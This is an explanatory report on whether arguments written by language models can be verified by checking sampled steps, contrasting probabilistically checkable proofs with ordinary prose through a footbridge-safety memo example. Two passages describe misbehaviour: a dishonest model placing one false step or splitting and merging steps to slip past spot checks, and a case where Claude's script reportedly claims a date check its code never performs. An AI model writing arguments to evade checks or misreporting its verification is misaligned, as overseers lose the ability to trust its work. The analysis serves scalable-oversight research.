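# Verifying natural-language reasoning by checking sampled parts of an argument

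## What does it mean to verify an argument by sampling it?

Verifying an argument by sampling means checking a few randomly chosen parts and accepting or rejecting the conclusion on that basis, without reading the rest. Auditors check invoices this way. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have been developing a mathematical theory of such checking for formal proofs, with exact statements of how often a checker accepts a false claim. They know much less about arguments in ordinary language, such as a legal opinion, a literature review or the reasoning a language model writes to support an answer. This report covers whether a reader can verify those by sampling too, and what the reader may believe afterwards.

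The question has become practical because models write arguments faster than people can read them. In *Ignore the Writing*, a proposal for reforming peer review, Kostakos (2026) asserts, without measuring it, that one author can now produce more credible-looking papers in a weekend than a conference subcommittee reviews in a whole round. In software, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company that had set out to double its output of code changes with AI. Ten months later, output had nearly doubled, each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, and automated review covered more of them than human review did. Human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. The rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat, so the less thorough review did no visible harm, though these rates only reflect faults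 that somebody noticed.

Training a model raises the same difficulty. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that learns to draft contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage has to be right, and only human judgement can settle whether it is. But paying an expert to read an entire contract for each training label is too expensive.

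In parts of mathematics, a program can check every step of an argument, so no sampling is needed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he published it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a small program can check in full. No human will read those lines, but Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he ran four machine checks on the proof's 175,187 files and all finished without errors. Sampling matters where no such program exists because each step calls for judgement, such as whether a precedent applies or whether a study supports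 the sentence that cites it.

Another model could do all the reading, and Kostakos expects peer review to end up that way. But someone must still decide how far to trust that model, and judgement that people already trust remains scarce.

Some mathematicians and computer scientists think this approach is misguided. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) wrote *The Industrialization of Noise* in response to OpenAI's release of 722 machine-written mathematical manuscripts in one day. They argue that a theorem becomes credible only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that people's limited attention will not keep up with automated output. They are right that sampling does not produce understanding. At most, a sampled check helps a reader decide whether to accept a claim, which is often all the reader needs and all that a training label records.

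### The parties and the two guarantees

An employee returns from a long trip and claims $8,000 in expenses on a form with 200 lines and a receipt for each. The accounts clerk has 15 minutes to check it.

The employee is the **prover**, who offers an argument and whom the procedure cannot assume to be honest. In most work on AI, the prover is a model. The clerk is the **verifier**, who has limited time and decides whether to accept the claim. One line with its receipt is a **step**, the smallest part of an argument that someone judges as a unit, together with the premises it uses. The clerk makes a **local check** when she compares one line with its receipt and ignores the other 199 lines. The **judge** is whoever makes the comparison. Here the judge is the clerk, but it could also be a colleague or a model, and any of them might misread a smudged receipt.

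A good procedure needs two properties. **Completeness** means that a true claim has an argument the verifier accepts, so an honest employee with her receipts in order gets her money. **Soundness** means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover writes. This must hold even against an employee who knows the clerk's routine and fills in the form to get past it. The **soundness error** is the largest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim.

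Suppose the clerk adds up the column herself, so that a false total requires at least one false line. She then picks ten lines at random and pays if all ten match their receipts. An employee who invents a single line escapes detection 95% of the time, and inventing more lines would only raise the risk of being caught. The routine therefore has a soundness error of 95%, though its completeness is perfect if she reads the receipts correctly.

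Let x be the claim and w the argument for it. Completeness means that if x is true, there is some w that the verifier accepts with probability at least c. Soundness means that if x is false, the verifier accepts each w with probability at most s. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a standard definition in which c is 2/3, s is 1/3, and the verifier may also consult human judgement.

The exact numbers matter little because a verifier can repeat the procedure. If a verifier never rejects an honest argument, and accepts only when k independent runs all accept, a soundness error of s falls to s^k. With s at 1/3, five runs bring it below half a per cent. Repetition helps the clerk much less. Twenty runs of her routine lower her soundness error from 95% to 0.95^20, about 36%, and take 200 checks, enough to look at every line once.

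### A thousand steps

Now suppose that, instead of the form, the verifier has a written argument of 1,000 steps, on any subject, for a claim that may be false. The verifier picks steps at random after the prover has fixed the text, because a prover who knew the choice in advance would take care over only those steps. Assume for now that the judge gets every check right. A step is bad if it does not follow from the premises it uses, or if it asserts something false.

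If exactly one step in a 1,000-step argument is bad, checking 20 different steps chosen at random has a 2% chance of finding it. That chance is proportional to the number of steps checked, so a 95% chance requires checking 950 steps, which saves little work over reading the whole argument.

If 100 of an argument's 1,000 steps are bad, checking one step at random misses them with probability 0.9. Twenty independent checks all miss with probability 0.9^20, about 12%, so they find at least one bad step about 88% of the time.

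A general rule follows in two lines. When a fraction e of the steps is bad, the probability that k random checks all miss is

(1 − e)^k ≤ exp(−ek).

The right-hand side falls to 5% when ek equals ln 20, which is 2.996. So about 3/e checks give a 95% chance of finding a bad step. (The derivation lets the verifier draw the same step twice. Drawing different steps each time can only help.)

The rule does not depend on the length of the argument. If one step in ten is bad, 30 checks are enough whether the argument has 1,000 steps or a million. But if only one step is bad, a fixed number of checks is less likely to find it in a longer argument. In a million-step argument, 20 checks have a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding it.

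| Bad steps among 1,000 | Chance that 20 checks find one | Checks for a 95% chance | The 3/e rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 950 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 18% | 258 | 300 |
| 100 | 88% | 29 | 30 |

In the top row, the rule gives more checks than there are steps because it allows the same step to be checked more than once. It works well when the sample is small compared with the argument.

A reader who finds no errors in a sample can use the same arithmetic to estimate how many bad steps the argument might contain. If a tenth or more of the steps were bad, 30 checks would all come up clean less than 5% of the time. Thirty clean checks are therefore good evidence that fewer than a tenth of the steps are bad, but hardly any evidence that none are. In a chain of deductions, where each step depends on the one before, a single bad step is enough to leave the conclusion unsupported.

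Whether sampling works then depends on how many bad steps a false claim forces the prover to write. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows both extremes. A claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose the prover says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers are correct and support it, so the prover has misreported at least a sixth of the field. All of those misreports are among the two thirds that the prover listed as supporting. A checker who draws one paper at random from that list therefore finds a misreport with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four. By the 3/e rule, a dozen draws are enough, however large the field is.

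Suppose the prover says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. A single misreported paper would flip the majority, so the checker has to go through all 50.

Li and colleagues think readers should be suspicious of any argument that is so sensitive to each item when each item is a fuzzy human judgement. That seems right for surveys of evidence. It is harder to accept for a mathematical proof or a legal argument built on a chain of conditions, because an honest argument of either kind may need every step.

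Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) formalise the favourable case in *How to Avoid Debate*. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the judgements it relies on change. A verifier can spot-check such a computation, and in one of their protocols the number of judgements the verifier needs grows as 1/ε, as in the 3/e rule. They note that the verifier may have to check every judgement if the output depends on all of them being correct.

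Any sampling method must ensure that an argument for a false claim contains many bad steps, however cleverly the prover writes it. Formal proofs can be rewritten in a redundant code that spreads any error across much of the text. A prover who writes ordinary prose doesn't have to use such a code, and can put a single bad step where it is least likely to be noticed.

### What a check might establish

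If the checks go well, a reader might want to infer that the conclusion is true, that the written argument supports it, or that the text reflects how the model reached its answer. These three claims are easy to confuse, but recent mathematics includes clear cases in which some are true and others are false.

In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with an accompanying Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If Hansen is right, the conclusion is true, but the argument in the paper may or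 may not support it.

The gap is wider for the Riemann Hypothesis. The machine checks all passed, but as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* points out, there is still no conventional, human-readable explanation. Rubinstein has started writing one with the help of several models. His 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions, none of which it proves outright. A verifier who sampled that draft could fairly say that it does not yet establish its conclusion, but this would not be evidence against the Riemann Hypothesis.

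A bad step in an argument is weaker evidence against its conclusion than it looks. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) classifies 656 mathematical preprints from before August 2026 by the counterexamples found in them. About 30% had an error with a simple repair, and about 6% had a central claim that needed reworking. A verifier who rejects every argument with a bad step will therefore reject arguments for many true claims. This does not violate completeness, which requires only that a true claim have some argument the verifier accepts, such as the repaired version.

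Checking an argument's steps against their premises does not show how the model reached its answer. OpenAI obtained an earlier batch of ten mathematical results from an internal version of its Astra model. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the company explains that humans then worked with the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. A reader could confirm every line of such a manuscript and learn very little about the search that came before it. Similarly, when a model prints its reasoning next to an everyday answer, each step may follow from the last even though the model settled on the answer by some other route. To find out whether it did, a researcher would need evidence about the model itself, such as whether its answer changes when someone alters the printed reasoning.

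The following sections discuss whether an argument's conclusion is true and how well the written argument supports it. Local checks provide direct evidence about that support. They provide evidence about the conclusion's truth only indirectly, when the premises are true and the steps together are enough to establish the conclusion.

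## How can a formal proof be checked by reading a few symbols?

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is a formal proof rewritten so that a verifier who reads a few randomly chosen symbols will probably notice if the claim is false. Any attempted proof of a false claim fails at least a fixed share of the verifier's possible checks. That share and the number of symbols read per check don't depend on the proof's length.

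### The PCP theorem

The theorem is about a class of claims called NP. A claim belongs to NP if, whenever it is true, it has a proof that a computer can check by reading all of it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the claim's length n. One example is the claim that each point of a network can take one of three colours so that no two linked points match, for which a valid colouring is the proof. Another is the claim that a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a given formal system.

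In *On the Work of Madhu Sudan*, Goldwasser defines the class PCP[r, q] by the requirements on its verifiers. A verifier reads the claim, tosses O(r(n)) coins (at most a constant times r(n)), uses the results to choose O(q(n)) bits of the proof, reads those bits, and accepts or rejects, all in polynomial time. It must have perfect completeness and a soundness error below 1/2.

Limiting the number of coin tosses also limits how long the proof needs to be. Wu points out in *PCP (i)* that R coin tosses have only 2^R outcomes, so a verifier who reads q bits each time can reach at most q × 2^R positions. If R is 3 log₂ n, the proof needs at most q × n³ symbols.

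The PCP theorem states that NP = PCP[log n, 1]. Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem*, spell this out for three-colouring. There is a verifier, a constant γ > 0 and a polynomial size(n) such that, for every network G with n points:

- if G has a valid three-colouring, there is a proof of size(n) bits that the verifier accepts with probability 1;
- if G has none, the verifier rejects every string of size(n) bits with probability at least γ.

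The verifier runs in polynomial time, tosses O(log n) coins and reads a constant number of bits. Since a computer can translate any NP claim into a three-colouring claim, the result covers all of NP. Repeating the procedure a fixed number of times brings the soundness error below 1/2.

The constant can be as small as three. Wu reports a theorem by Johan Håstad that any NP claim can be translated into a list of conditions, each involving three bits. If the claim is true, some assignment of bits meets every condition, but if it is false, no assignment meets more than slightly over 7/8 of them. A verifier who picks one condition at random and reads its three bits therefore rejects a false claim with probability just under 1/8. Twenty-four such checks, 72 bits in all, reduce the soundness error to about 4%. Harsha (2007) notes in *Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem* that a verifier of bits must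 read at least three unless P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly settle any claim whose proofs they can quickly check.

The verifier still has to read the whole claim, even though it reads only a few symbols of the proof. If the claim is that a million equations have a common solution, the verifier has to read all million equations. *The PCP Theorem and Hardness of Approximation*, a set of course notes from the University of Washington, states that the theorem reduces the number of accesses to the proof, and that reducing the verifier's running time is a separate line of work.

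Someone also has to write the encoded proof, which requires first finding a complete ordinary proof. Goldwasser notes that a polynomial-time procedure can then convert it. The encoded version is longer than the original, but not enormously so in recent constructions. Those in *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (2024) have length proportional to n, up to powers of log n.

A rejection shows that the encoded text is faulty, but not which step of the original argument went wrong, or even that the claim is false. The guarantee holds only if the prover cannot change the text once the verifier starts making random choices. In practice, this requires a commitment, a short message that binds the prover to a long text.

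### Turning a claim into equations

*Notes on Complexity Theory* (Katz, 2008) works through the simplest construction. Its encoded proofs are far too long for anyone to write, but the verifier reads only 11 bits of each one. The proof of the full theorem uses most of the same ideas.

All the arithmetic is on the bits 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0, so a sum is 1 when an odd number of its terms are 1. Translating logic into this arithmetic is called arithmetisation. The statement "a and b" becomes the product ab, and "a or b or c" holds exactly when (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c) = 0. Multiplying that out gives a term abc with three unknowns, so the translator introduces a new unknown w, adds the equation w = ab, and writes wc instead. The resulting quadratic equations have a solution exactly when the original claim is true. They can't be quickly translated into linear equations unless P = NP, because computers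 solve linear equations quickly.

Take four equations in three unknown bits:

a + b = 1
bc = 0
ac = 1
a + c = 1

The equation ac = 1 forces a and c both to be 1, and then a + c is 0. So the claim that this system has a solution is false. A prover defending it anyway might propose a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, which breaks only the last equation.

A verifier who checks one random equation catches this a quarter of the time. If there were 1,000 equations and the proposal broke one, the chance would be 1 in 1,000. A single bad step in a long argument is hard to catch for the same reason.

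The verifier can instead toss a coin for each equation and add together those whose coins come up heads. If the proposal breaks any equation, it breaks this random sum with probability exactly 1/2. To see why, suppose the verifier tosses the coin for one broken equation last. Before that toss, the proposal either satisfies or breaks the sum of the equations chosen so far. Adding the broken equation to a satisfied sum breaks it, while adding it to a broken sum repairs it because the two errors cancel. Either way, exactly one result of the last toss leaves a broken sum.

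In the example, adding the last two equations gives ac + a + c = 0. The proposal makes the left side 1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so the verifier rejects. The probability of rejection is 1/2 whether the proposal violates one equation in four or one in a million.

### The table of parities

A random sum of a thousand equations may involve most of the unknowns, though, and a verifier who reads all their values saves no work. To avoid this, the prover writes down in advance the value of every sum the verifier might need.

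Start with sums of the unknowns themselves and leave the products for later. The sum of a set of bits is called its parity. Label each set with a string that marks its members, so that 101 stands for a + c. For the proposal a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, the table of all parities is:

| Set | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

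This table is the Hadamard code of the three bits. If the prover changes c from 1 to 0, the entries for 001, 011, 101 and 111 change. The tables for any two different proposals differ in exactly half their entries, for the same reason that a random sum catches a broken equation half the time.

But the prover may fill the table with whatever bits will help convince the verifier instead of genuine parities, so the verifier needs a way to test the table without reading much of it.

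The entry at string x is f(x), and strings are added bit by bit, so 011 + 110 = 101. A table lists the parities of some proposal exactly when it is linear, meaning that f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. The linearity test reads three entries to check this equation for one random pair x, y. A table's distance from linear is the smallest fraction of its entries that would have to change to make it linear. A table at distance d fails the test with probability at least d.

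Suppose the prover changes the last entry, 111, from 0 to 1. One entry in eight is now wrong, so d is 12.5%. Of the 64 ordered pairs (x, y), 18 fail the test, so the verifier rejects with probability 28%.

Katz's second proof of the guarantee is short enough to give here. For each linear table g, let the score of g be the fraction of entries where f agrees with g minus the fraction where it disagrees. If f is at distance d from linear, the highest score is 1 − 2d. Fourier analysis supplies two facts: the squares of the scores add up to 1, and the test accepts with probability

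1/2 + 1/2 × (the sum of the cubes of the scores).

Each cube is at most the highest score times the corresponding square, so the cubes add up to at most 1 − 2d. The test therefore accepts with probability at most 1/2 + (1 − 2d)/2 = 1 − d.

In the example, the original table has a score of 3/4, and the seven other linear tables have scores of 1/4 or −1/4. Their squares are 9/16 and seven times 1/16, which add up to 1.

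A table with very few wrong entries will usually pass. If the verifier then looked up only the entry it needed, it could read a wrong value, because the prover could have put the wrong entries there. Self-correction avoids this. To find the correct value at x, the verifier picks a random string r, reads f(r) and f(r + x), and adds them. If both entries are right, their sum is right by linearity. Each position, taken alone, is uniformly random, so each entry is wrong with probability at most d, and the result is wrong with probability at most 2d.

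We can test self-correction on the corrupted entry at 111. With r = 010, the verifier reads f(010) = 0 and f(101) = 0, and gets the correct value 0. It reads the corrupted entry only when r = 000 or r = 111, so self-correction succeeds for six of the eight choices of r.

These tools come from research on computer programs. Trevisan (2004) recounts in *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* that several researchers in the late 1980s were asking what to do with a program that might give wrong answers on some inputs. They used a self-test to reject any program with many wrong answers, then a self-corrector to get reliable answers from a program with few. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised the linearity test as one such self-test. An encoded proof can take the program's place, since both are large tables of answers that the verifier does not trust.

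### Eleven bits

The equations contain products such as ac, but a table of parities of a, b and c does not cover products. So the prover writes a larger table, which gives the parity of each subset of the n² products of two unknowns. These products include the unknowns themselves, because a × a = a when a is a bit. Three unknowns have nine products, so the table has 2^9 = 512 entries.

This opens another way to cheat. The prover could write a perfectly linear table for nine bits that are not the products of any three. To rule that out, the verifier picks two random sets of unknowns, such as {a, b} and {a, c}, and uses the identity

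(a + b)(a + c) = aa + ac + ba + bc.

The table should contain a + b, a + c, and the long sum on the right. If the nine bits are not genuine products, the identity fails with probability at least 1/4 for a random choice of sets.

The whole procedure has three tests, and the verifier accepts only if the table passes them all:

| Test | Bits read | Probability of catching the fault it looks for |
|---|---|---|
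| Linearity: is this nearly a table of parities? | 3 | at least 1/48 if the distance is 1/48 or more |
| Consistency: are they parities of genuine products? | 6 | at least 1/8 |
| Random sum: do the unknowns solve the equations? | 2 | at least 1/8 |

The consistency test uses self-correction, so it reads two bits for each of the three values it needs. When the table is within 1/48 of linear, the chance that any of those six bits is wrong is at most 6/48, so the test still catches an inconsistency with probability at least 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. The random sum would allow a better figure than 1/8, but Katz does not try to optimise the constants.

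If the equations have no solution, at least one of these faults is present whatever the prover writes, so the verifier rejects with probability at least 1/48 in one run. Repeating the test 143 times brings the soundness error below 5% and requires reading 1,573 bits, however many equations there are.

The proof is very long, however. With ten unknowns, the table has 2^100 entries, about 10^30. The construction proves only that NP lies inside PCP[poly(n), 1], where poly(n), the number of coins, stands for some fixed power of n. This is far more than log n coins, and the rest of the work on the theorem went into shortening the table while preserving the tests.

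### Shorter proofs from polynomials

The Hadamard code is wasteful because it includes every possible parity. Polynomials over a finite field spread errors just as well in far less space. A finite field is a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the remainders after division by 7.

The straight line that has the value 1 at t = 0 and the value 0 at t = 1 encodes the two bits 1 and 0 in that field. This line is the polynomial 1 − t, and its values at t = 0, 1, …, 6 give the encoding 1, 0, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2. If the second bit changes to 1, the line becomes the constant 1, and all seven values are 1. The two encodings agree only at t = 0, so changing this bit changes six of the seven symbols.

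The same holds for polynomials in several variables. If the field has q elements, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most a fraction d/q of points, so the prover chooses q much larger than d. To store n bits, the prover places them on a grid with about log n / log log n dimensions and about log n points along each side. The prover then finds a low-degree polynomial that passes through them and lists its values over the whole field. If q is a fixed power of log n, the list's length is polynomial in n.

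The low-degree test serves the same purpose as the linearity test. When a polynomial of degree d in many variables is restricted to a straight line, it becomes a polynomial of degree at most d in one variable. The prover adds a second table that gives this one-variable polynomial for every line. The verifier picks a random line and a random point on it, then checks whether the two tables agree at that point. Amireddy and colleagues restate the guarantee that, over a large enough field, if the test rejects with a small enough probability δ, the main table differs from some low-degree polynomial in at most a fraction 4δ of its entries.

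The verifier still has to check the claim itself. Arithmetisation turns the claim into the statement that a certain polynomial, built from the prover's, is zero at every point of the grid. Checking random grid points would probably miss a single failure. The verifier instead uses the fact that a one-variable polynomial that is zero at t = 0 and t = 1 must equal t(t − 1) times another polynomial. The prover writes out that other polynomial as well, and the verifier tests the equality at a random point of the field, where two different polynomials rarely agree. The test for several variables works the same way.

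Babai, Fortnow and Lund used polynomials in 1990 to show that a polynomial-time verifier can check proofs of exponential length. Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy (1991) scaled the method down to NP. They also reduced the verifier's running time to a power of log n, provided that the claim, like the proof, is written in an error-correcting code. Without this encoding, a verifier that reads only part of the claim could miss a small change that makes it false.

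Their verifier still read a number of bits that grew with n. The low-degree test has a similar problem because, although its verifier reads only two entries, the entry for a line contains d + 1 field elements. Arora and Safra (1992) avoided reading such long entries by using composition, in which the verifier uses a smaller PCP to check that the entries would pass. This brought the number of bits read below log n. Later that year, Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy reduced it to a constant, which completed the proof of the theorem.

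The Hadamard code proved useful at the last stage, where the string to encode is very short. The code's length is exponential in the length of the string, but a string of log log n bits has an encoding of only log n bits. *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* still uses the Hadamard code of a solution and its pairwise products as a component.

### Gap amplification

Each outcome of the verifier's coin flips selects a condition, or constraint, on a few bits of the proof. A PCP is therefore a long list of constraints, and the probability of rejection is the fraction of them that the proof violates. By the PCP theorem, a computer can translate any NP claim into a list of constraints such that, if the claim is false, every proof violates at least a constant fraction of them.

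An ordinary translation guarantees much less. If the claim is false, every assignment violates at least one constraint, but that may be only one in a thousand. In *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification*, Dinur (2005) defines the satisfiability gap as the smallest fraction of constraints that any assignment violates, and proves that a computer can double this gap while making the list of constraints only a constant factor longer.

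The main step links two unknowns in a network if they share a constraint, then replaces the constraints with new ones that each cover a short walk through the network. Each new unknown records a value for every old unknown nearby, and each new constraint checks that the records along its walk agree and satisfy the old constraints. A violated constraint lies on many walks, so the share of violated constraints is larger in the new list than in the old one. The records are longer than the values they replace, so composition with a small PCP shortens them before the next round.

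If the gap starts at 1/1,000, seven doublings raise it to 128/1,000, or about 1/8. With m constraints, the gap reaches a constant after at most about log₂ m rounds. If each round makes the list C times longer, the list grows by a total factor of C^(log₂ m), which equals m^(log₂ C), a fixed power of m. The verifier then picks one constraint at random from the final list and reads the values of its few unknowns.

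A prover who could get by with one bad step in a thousand now has to write a constant fraction of them.

Dinur's method, published in its final version in 2007, made the theorem much easier to teach. According to the University of Washington's notes, the original proof may have run to 100 pages, later simplifications cut it to about 30 dense pages, and Dinur's took about a dozen.

Amireddy and colleagues have since simplified the algebraic route. They avoid composition by splitting exponents into digits. For example, t^37 is the product of t^30 and t^7, with one factor for each digit. Giving each of the ten possible digits in each place its own variable turns a one-variable polynomial of degree 99 into a polynomial of degree 2 in 20 variables. The verifier can test a polynomial of such low degree with a constant number of reads. Their instructions for the verifier and for the honest prover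 each take about a page. They also have a working Python version, and a colleague has formalised their proof of the PCP theorem in Lean, so a computer can check every step.

### The three ingredients

All of these constructions depend on a fixed formal meaning for every symbol, algebraic redundancy, and a theorem that a proof is valid as a whole if it passes local tests.

The fixed meaning lets the verifier do every check by arithmetic. Once the prover has chosen a solution, each entry in the table has one correct value, and two verifiers who read the same bits will always reach the same result. This exactness matters most for the random sum, which can combine hundreds of equations into one only because each equation is either satisfied or broken.

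The verifier can recompute any entry of a Hadamard table from many different pairs of other entries, so if a prover changes one entry, it conflicts with all of those pairs. To avoid any conflict, the prover has to write the valid table of a different proposal, and that table differs from the first in half of its entries.

Redundancy helps only if the test suits it. Suppose a prover encodes a single bit by writing it 1,000 times, and the verifier compares a random entry with the next one. A prover who writes 500 zeros followed by 500 ones fails only one of the 999 possible comparisons, although the text is as far from a valid encoding as it can be. Comparing two entries chosen independently would expose it half the time. Ruling out such flaws in a test requires a theorem about every text a prover could write, including those designed to pass. The guarantees for the linearity test and the low-degree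 test are theorems of this kind, and they allow a verifier who has seen a few matching bits to conclude that a valid proof exists.

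## Why can ordinary prose not be sampled in the same way?

Ordinary prose lacks all three ingredients of an encoded proof. The meaning of a sentence can depend on text elsewhere, an error in one place need not conflict with anything in another, and no theorem guarantees that an argument is valid when each of its parts looks fine. Suppose a town council asks a model whether a footbridge can stay open over the winter, and the model writes:

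1. In this memo, a defect is "major" if it would cost more than £10,000 to repair.
2. In June, inspectors examined every part of the bridge.
3. They found no major defects.
4. A bridge with no major defects can carry its rated load.
5. So this bridge can carry its rated load.
6. Its rated load is 200 people.
7. On working days, there are never more than 80 people on the bridge at once.
8. At weekends, there are never more than 150.
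9. So the crowd on the bridge never exceeds its rated load.
10. So the bridge can safely stay open all winter.

A judge who reads these sentences one at a time could easily accept all ten, and the bridge could still be unsafe.

### One wrong number

Suppose the rated load is really 100 people, so that weekend crowds overload the bridge. Sentence 9 still appears to follow from sentences 6, 7 and 8, and a judge who checks it only against those sentences will probably pass it. To find the error, the judge has to check sentence 6 against the bridge's records. A random draw picks that sentence one time in ten, or one time in a thousand if the argument has 1,000 sentences.

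Changing one bit changed half the entries in the parity table for three bits, but the model can write 200 instead of 100 in the memo without changing another word, so reading more of the memo doesn't help. Listing premises doesn't help either, because sentence 6 is already a stated premise. Comparing pairs of sentences would help only if the model had also written down something that depends on the rated load, such as the thickness of the beams.

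### Words that depend on other passages

Suppose the inspectors found a loose bolt that would cost £50 to fix. Under the definition in sentence 1, this is not a major defect, so sentence 3 is true. A judge who sees only sentence 3 might call it false, or accept it and conclude that the inspectors found nothing dangerous. This kind of misreading can't happen with an encoded proof, because the position of each symbol fixes what it stands for.

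The verifier can solve the problem here by showing the judge each sampled sentence together with the definitions of its terms. This adds little reading for the memo, but a clause in a long contract may use several defined terms whose definitions use others, and the judge could have to read much of the document for a single check.

The same word causes worse trouble in sentence 4. An engineer who reads that sentence alone will take "major" to mean dangerous, and will agree with it. Sentence 3 is true in the memo's sense of "major" and sentence 4 is true in the ordinary sense, but sentence 5 follows only if both use the same sense. With the memo's definition substituted, sentence 4 becomes, "A bridge with no defect that would cost more than £10,000 to repair can carry its rated load." This is false because a £50 bolt may be holding up a beam.

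Authors often leave words such as "safe" or "reasonable" undefined, so the verifier has no definition to substitute. It can instead pick two passages that contain the word and ask the judge whether one meaning fits both. Suppose the word appears in 1,000 passages. If it has one sense in half of them and another sense in the rest, about half of all pairs conflict, and the judge will probably find the shift within a few comparisons. But if the sense differs in only one passage, only 0.2% of pairs conflict, even though one such passage is enough to invalidate an argument, as sentence 4 does.

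### What the author left out

The inspectors visited in June, but the council wants to know about the winter, so the memo depends on the unstated premise that nothing has damaged the bridge since then. The memo also omits public holidays, which are neither working days nor weekends, and 400 people might stand on the bridge to watch the New Year fireworks.

No sampled sentence contains either fault, because the model didn't write them down. Someone who reads the entire memo can miss them too. Sentence 5 doesn't follow from a June inspection alone, and sentence 9 doesn't follow from figures for two kinds of day. But to notice this, the judge has to think of the flood or the fireworks without any prompt from the text.

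Listing premises helps more here than reading more context. If the model must write down everything that sentence 9 relies on, the list has to include "Every day is either a working day or part of a weekend", which a judge can easily see is false. This works only if the judge refuses to assume anything not on the list. A judge who applied that rule strictly would also demand premises about the strength of cold steel and the weight of winter coats, and would reject almost every honest argument. A more lenient judge must decide which omissions are harmless, and a dishonest prover will try to make the harmful one look harmless.

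In the formal case, the verifier reads the whole claim, including every equation a solution must satisfy, so the prover cannot leave one out.

Converting prose into a more formal structure doesn't by itself supply what prose lacks. Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, had Claude turn 164 pages of briefs from a US Supreme Court case into a map of 40 arguments, joined by 92 links that mark attack or support. Claude then wrote a script, which confirmed that every link joins two arguments on the map but could not have detected an argument that Claude had left out. The script also reports that the order of the arguments fits the dates of the briefs, but the code printed in the paper never compares dates. Claude did add that judging legal accuracy would require an expert.

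### Where one step ends

The construction of an encoded proof determines what the verifier checks each time. In prose, the author decides where one step ends and the next begins, and can use that freedom to get a flawed argument past a sampled check.

The model could replace sentence 2 with 990 true sentences, one for each part that the inspectors examined. A single false sentence would then be one in a thousand instead of one in ten. Discarding irrelevant sentences wouldn't help the verifier, because the conclusion depends on every sentence.

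The model could also merge steps into one sentence, such as "The June inspection and the visitor counts show that the bridge is safe." A judge who samples that sentence has to evaluate the whole argument at once, with less information than the separate steps gave.

A step can be valid however large it is. Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, considers the rule that a step is good if a formal derivation leads from its premises to its conclusion. Researchers have formally derived the prime number theorem, which describes how common prime numbers are. Under this rule, anyone could prove the theorem in one step by stating the axioms of logic and then the theorem, but mathematicians would not accept this as a proof.

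A verifier needs a rule for how much one step of an argument may contain. More context and comparisons between passages don't provide one, and listing premises shows only which steps the conclusion depends on. Modular proof formats are one attempt to impose such a rule, by making a model divide its argument into parts that a judge can check separately.

### Do informal proofs indicate formal ones?

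Mathematicians write proofs in prose, with gaps and undefined words, but most of their results are correct. If informal proofs have some property that makes them reliable, a verifier might be able to use it.

On what philosophers call the standard view, that property is a connection to formal logic. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, quotes the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane's definition, under which a proof is rigorous if someone has written it, or could write it, as a series of inferences from the axioms of set theory by stated rules. Larvor (2022), in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, describes a subtler version that the philosopher Jody Azzouni proposed in 2004. In Azzouni's version, an informal proof meets the formal standard by indicating that a derivation exists, not by being an abbreviated derivation itself.

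If Azzouni was right, someone could in principle turn any correct informal proof into a formal one and then encode it. But an argument for a false claim has no corresponding formal proof, and a verifier who has read only a few sentences can't tell whether one exists. To use this correspondence, the verifier would need the formal proof itself, and almost nobody writes one.

Azzouni was also troubled that in most cases mathematicians had no formal derivation to respond to, since derivations were supposed to explain why they agree so readily. By 2009 he had dropped the term "derivation-indicator" and explained their agreement by packages of inference that belong to particular topics. Another critic, Yehuda Rav, argued that readers use their understanding of a step's terms and of the surrounding theory to work out why the step follows, and that no formal system captures this understanding.

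Larvor gives an example he credits to the mathematician Timothy Gowers. For any two potatoes, there is a loop of the same size and shape on both skins. The proof is to imagine one potato pushed into the other. The line where their surfaces meet lies on both skins. A reader checks this by picturing the potatoes. Mathematicians could formalise the proof, but the reader doesn't need a formal version to judge it. A judge with no sense of how solid objects intersect would learn little from the form of the sentences.

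### Deliberate gaps

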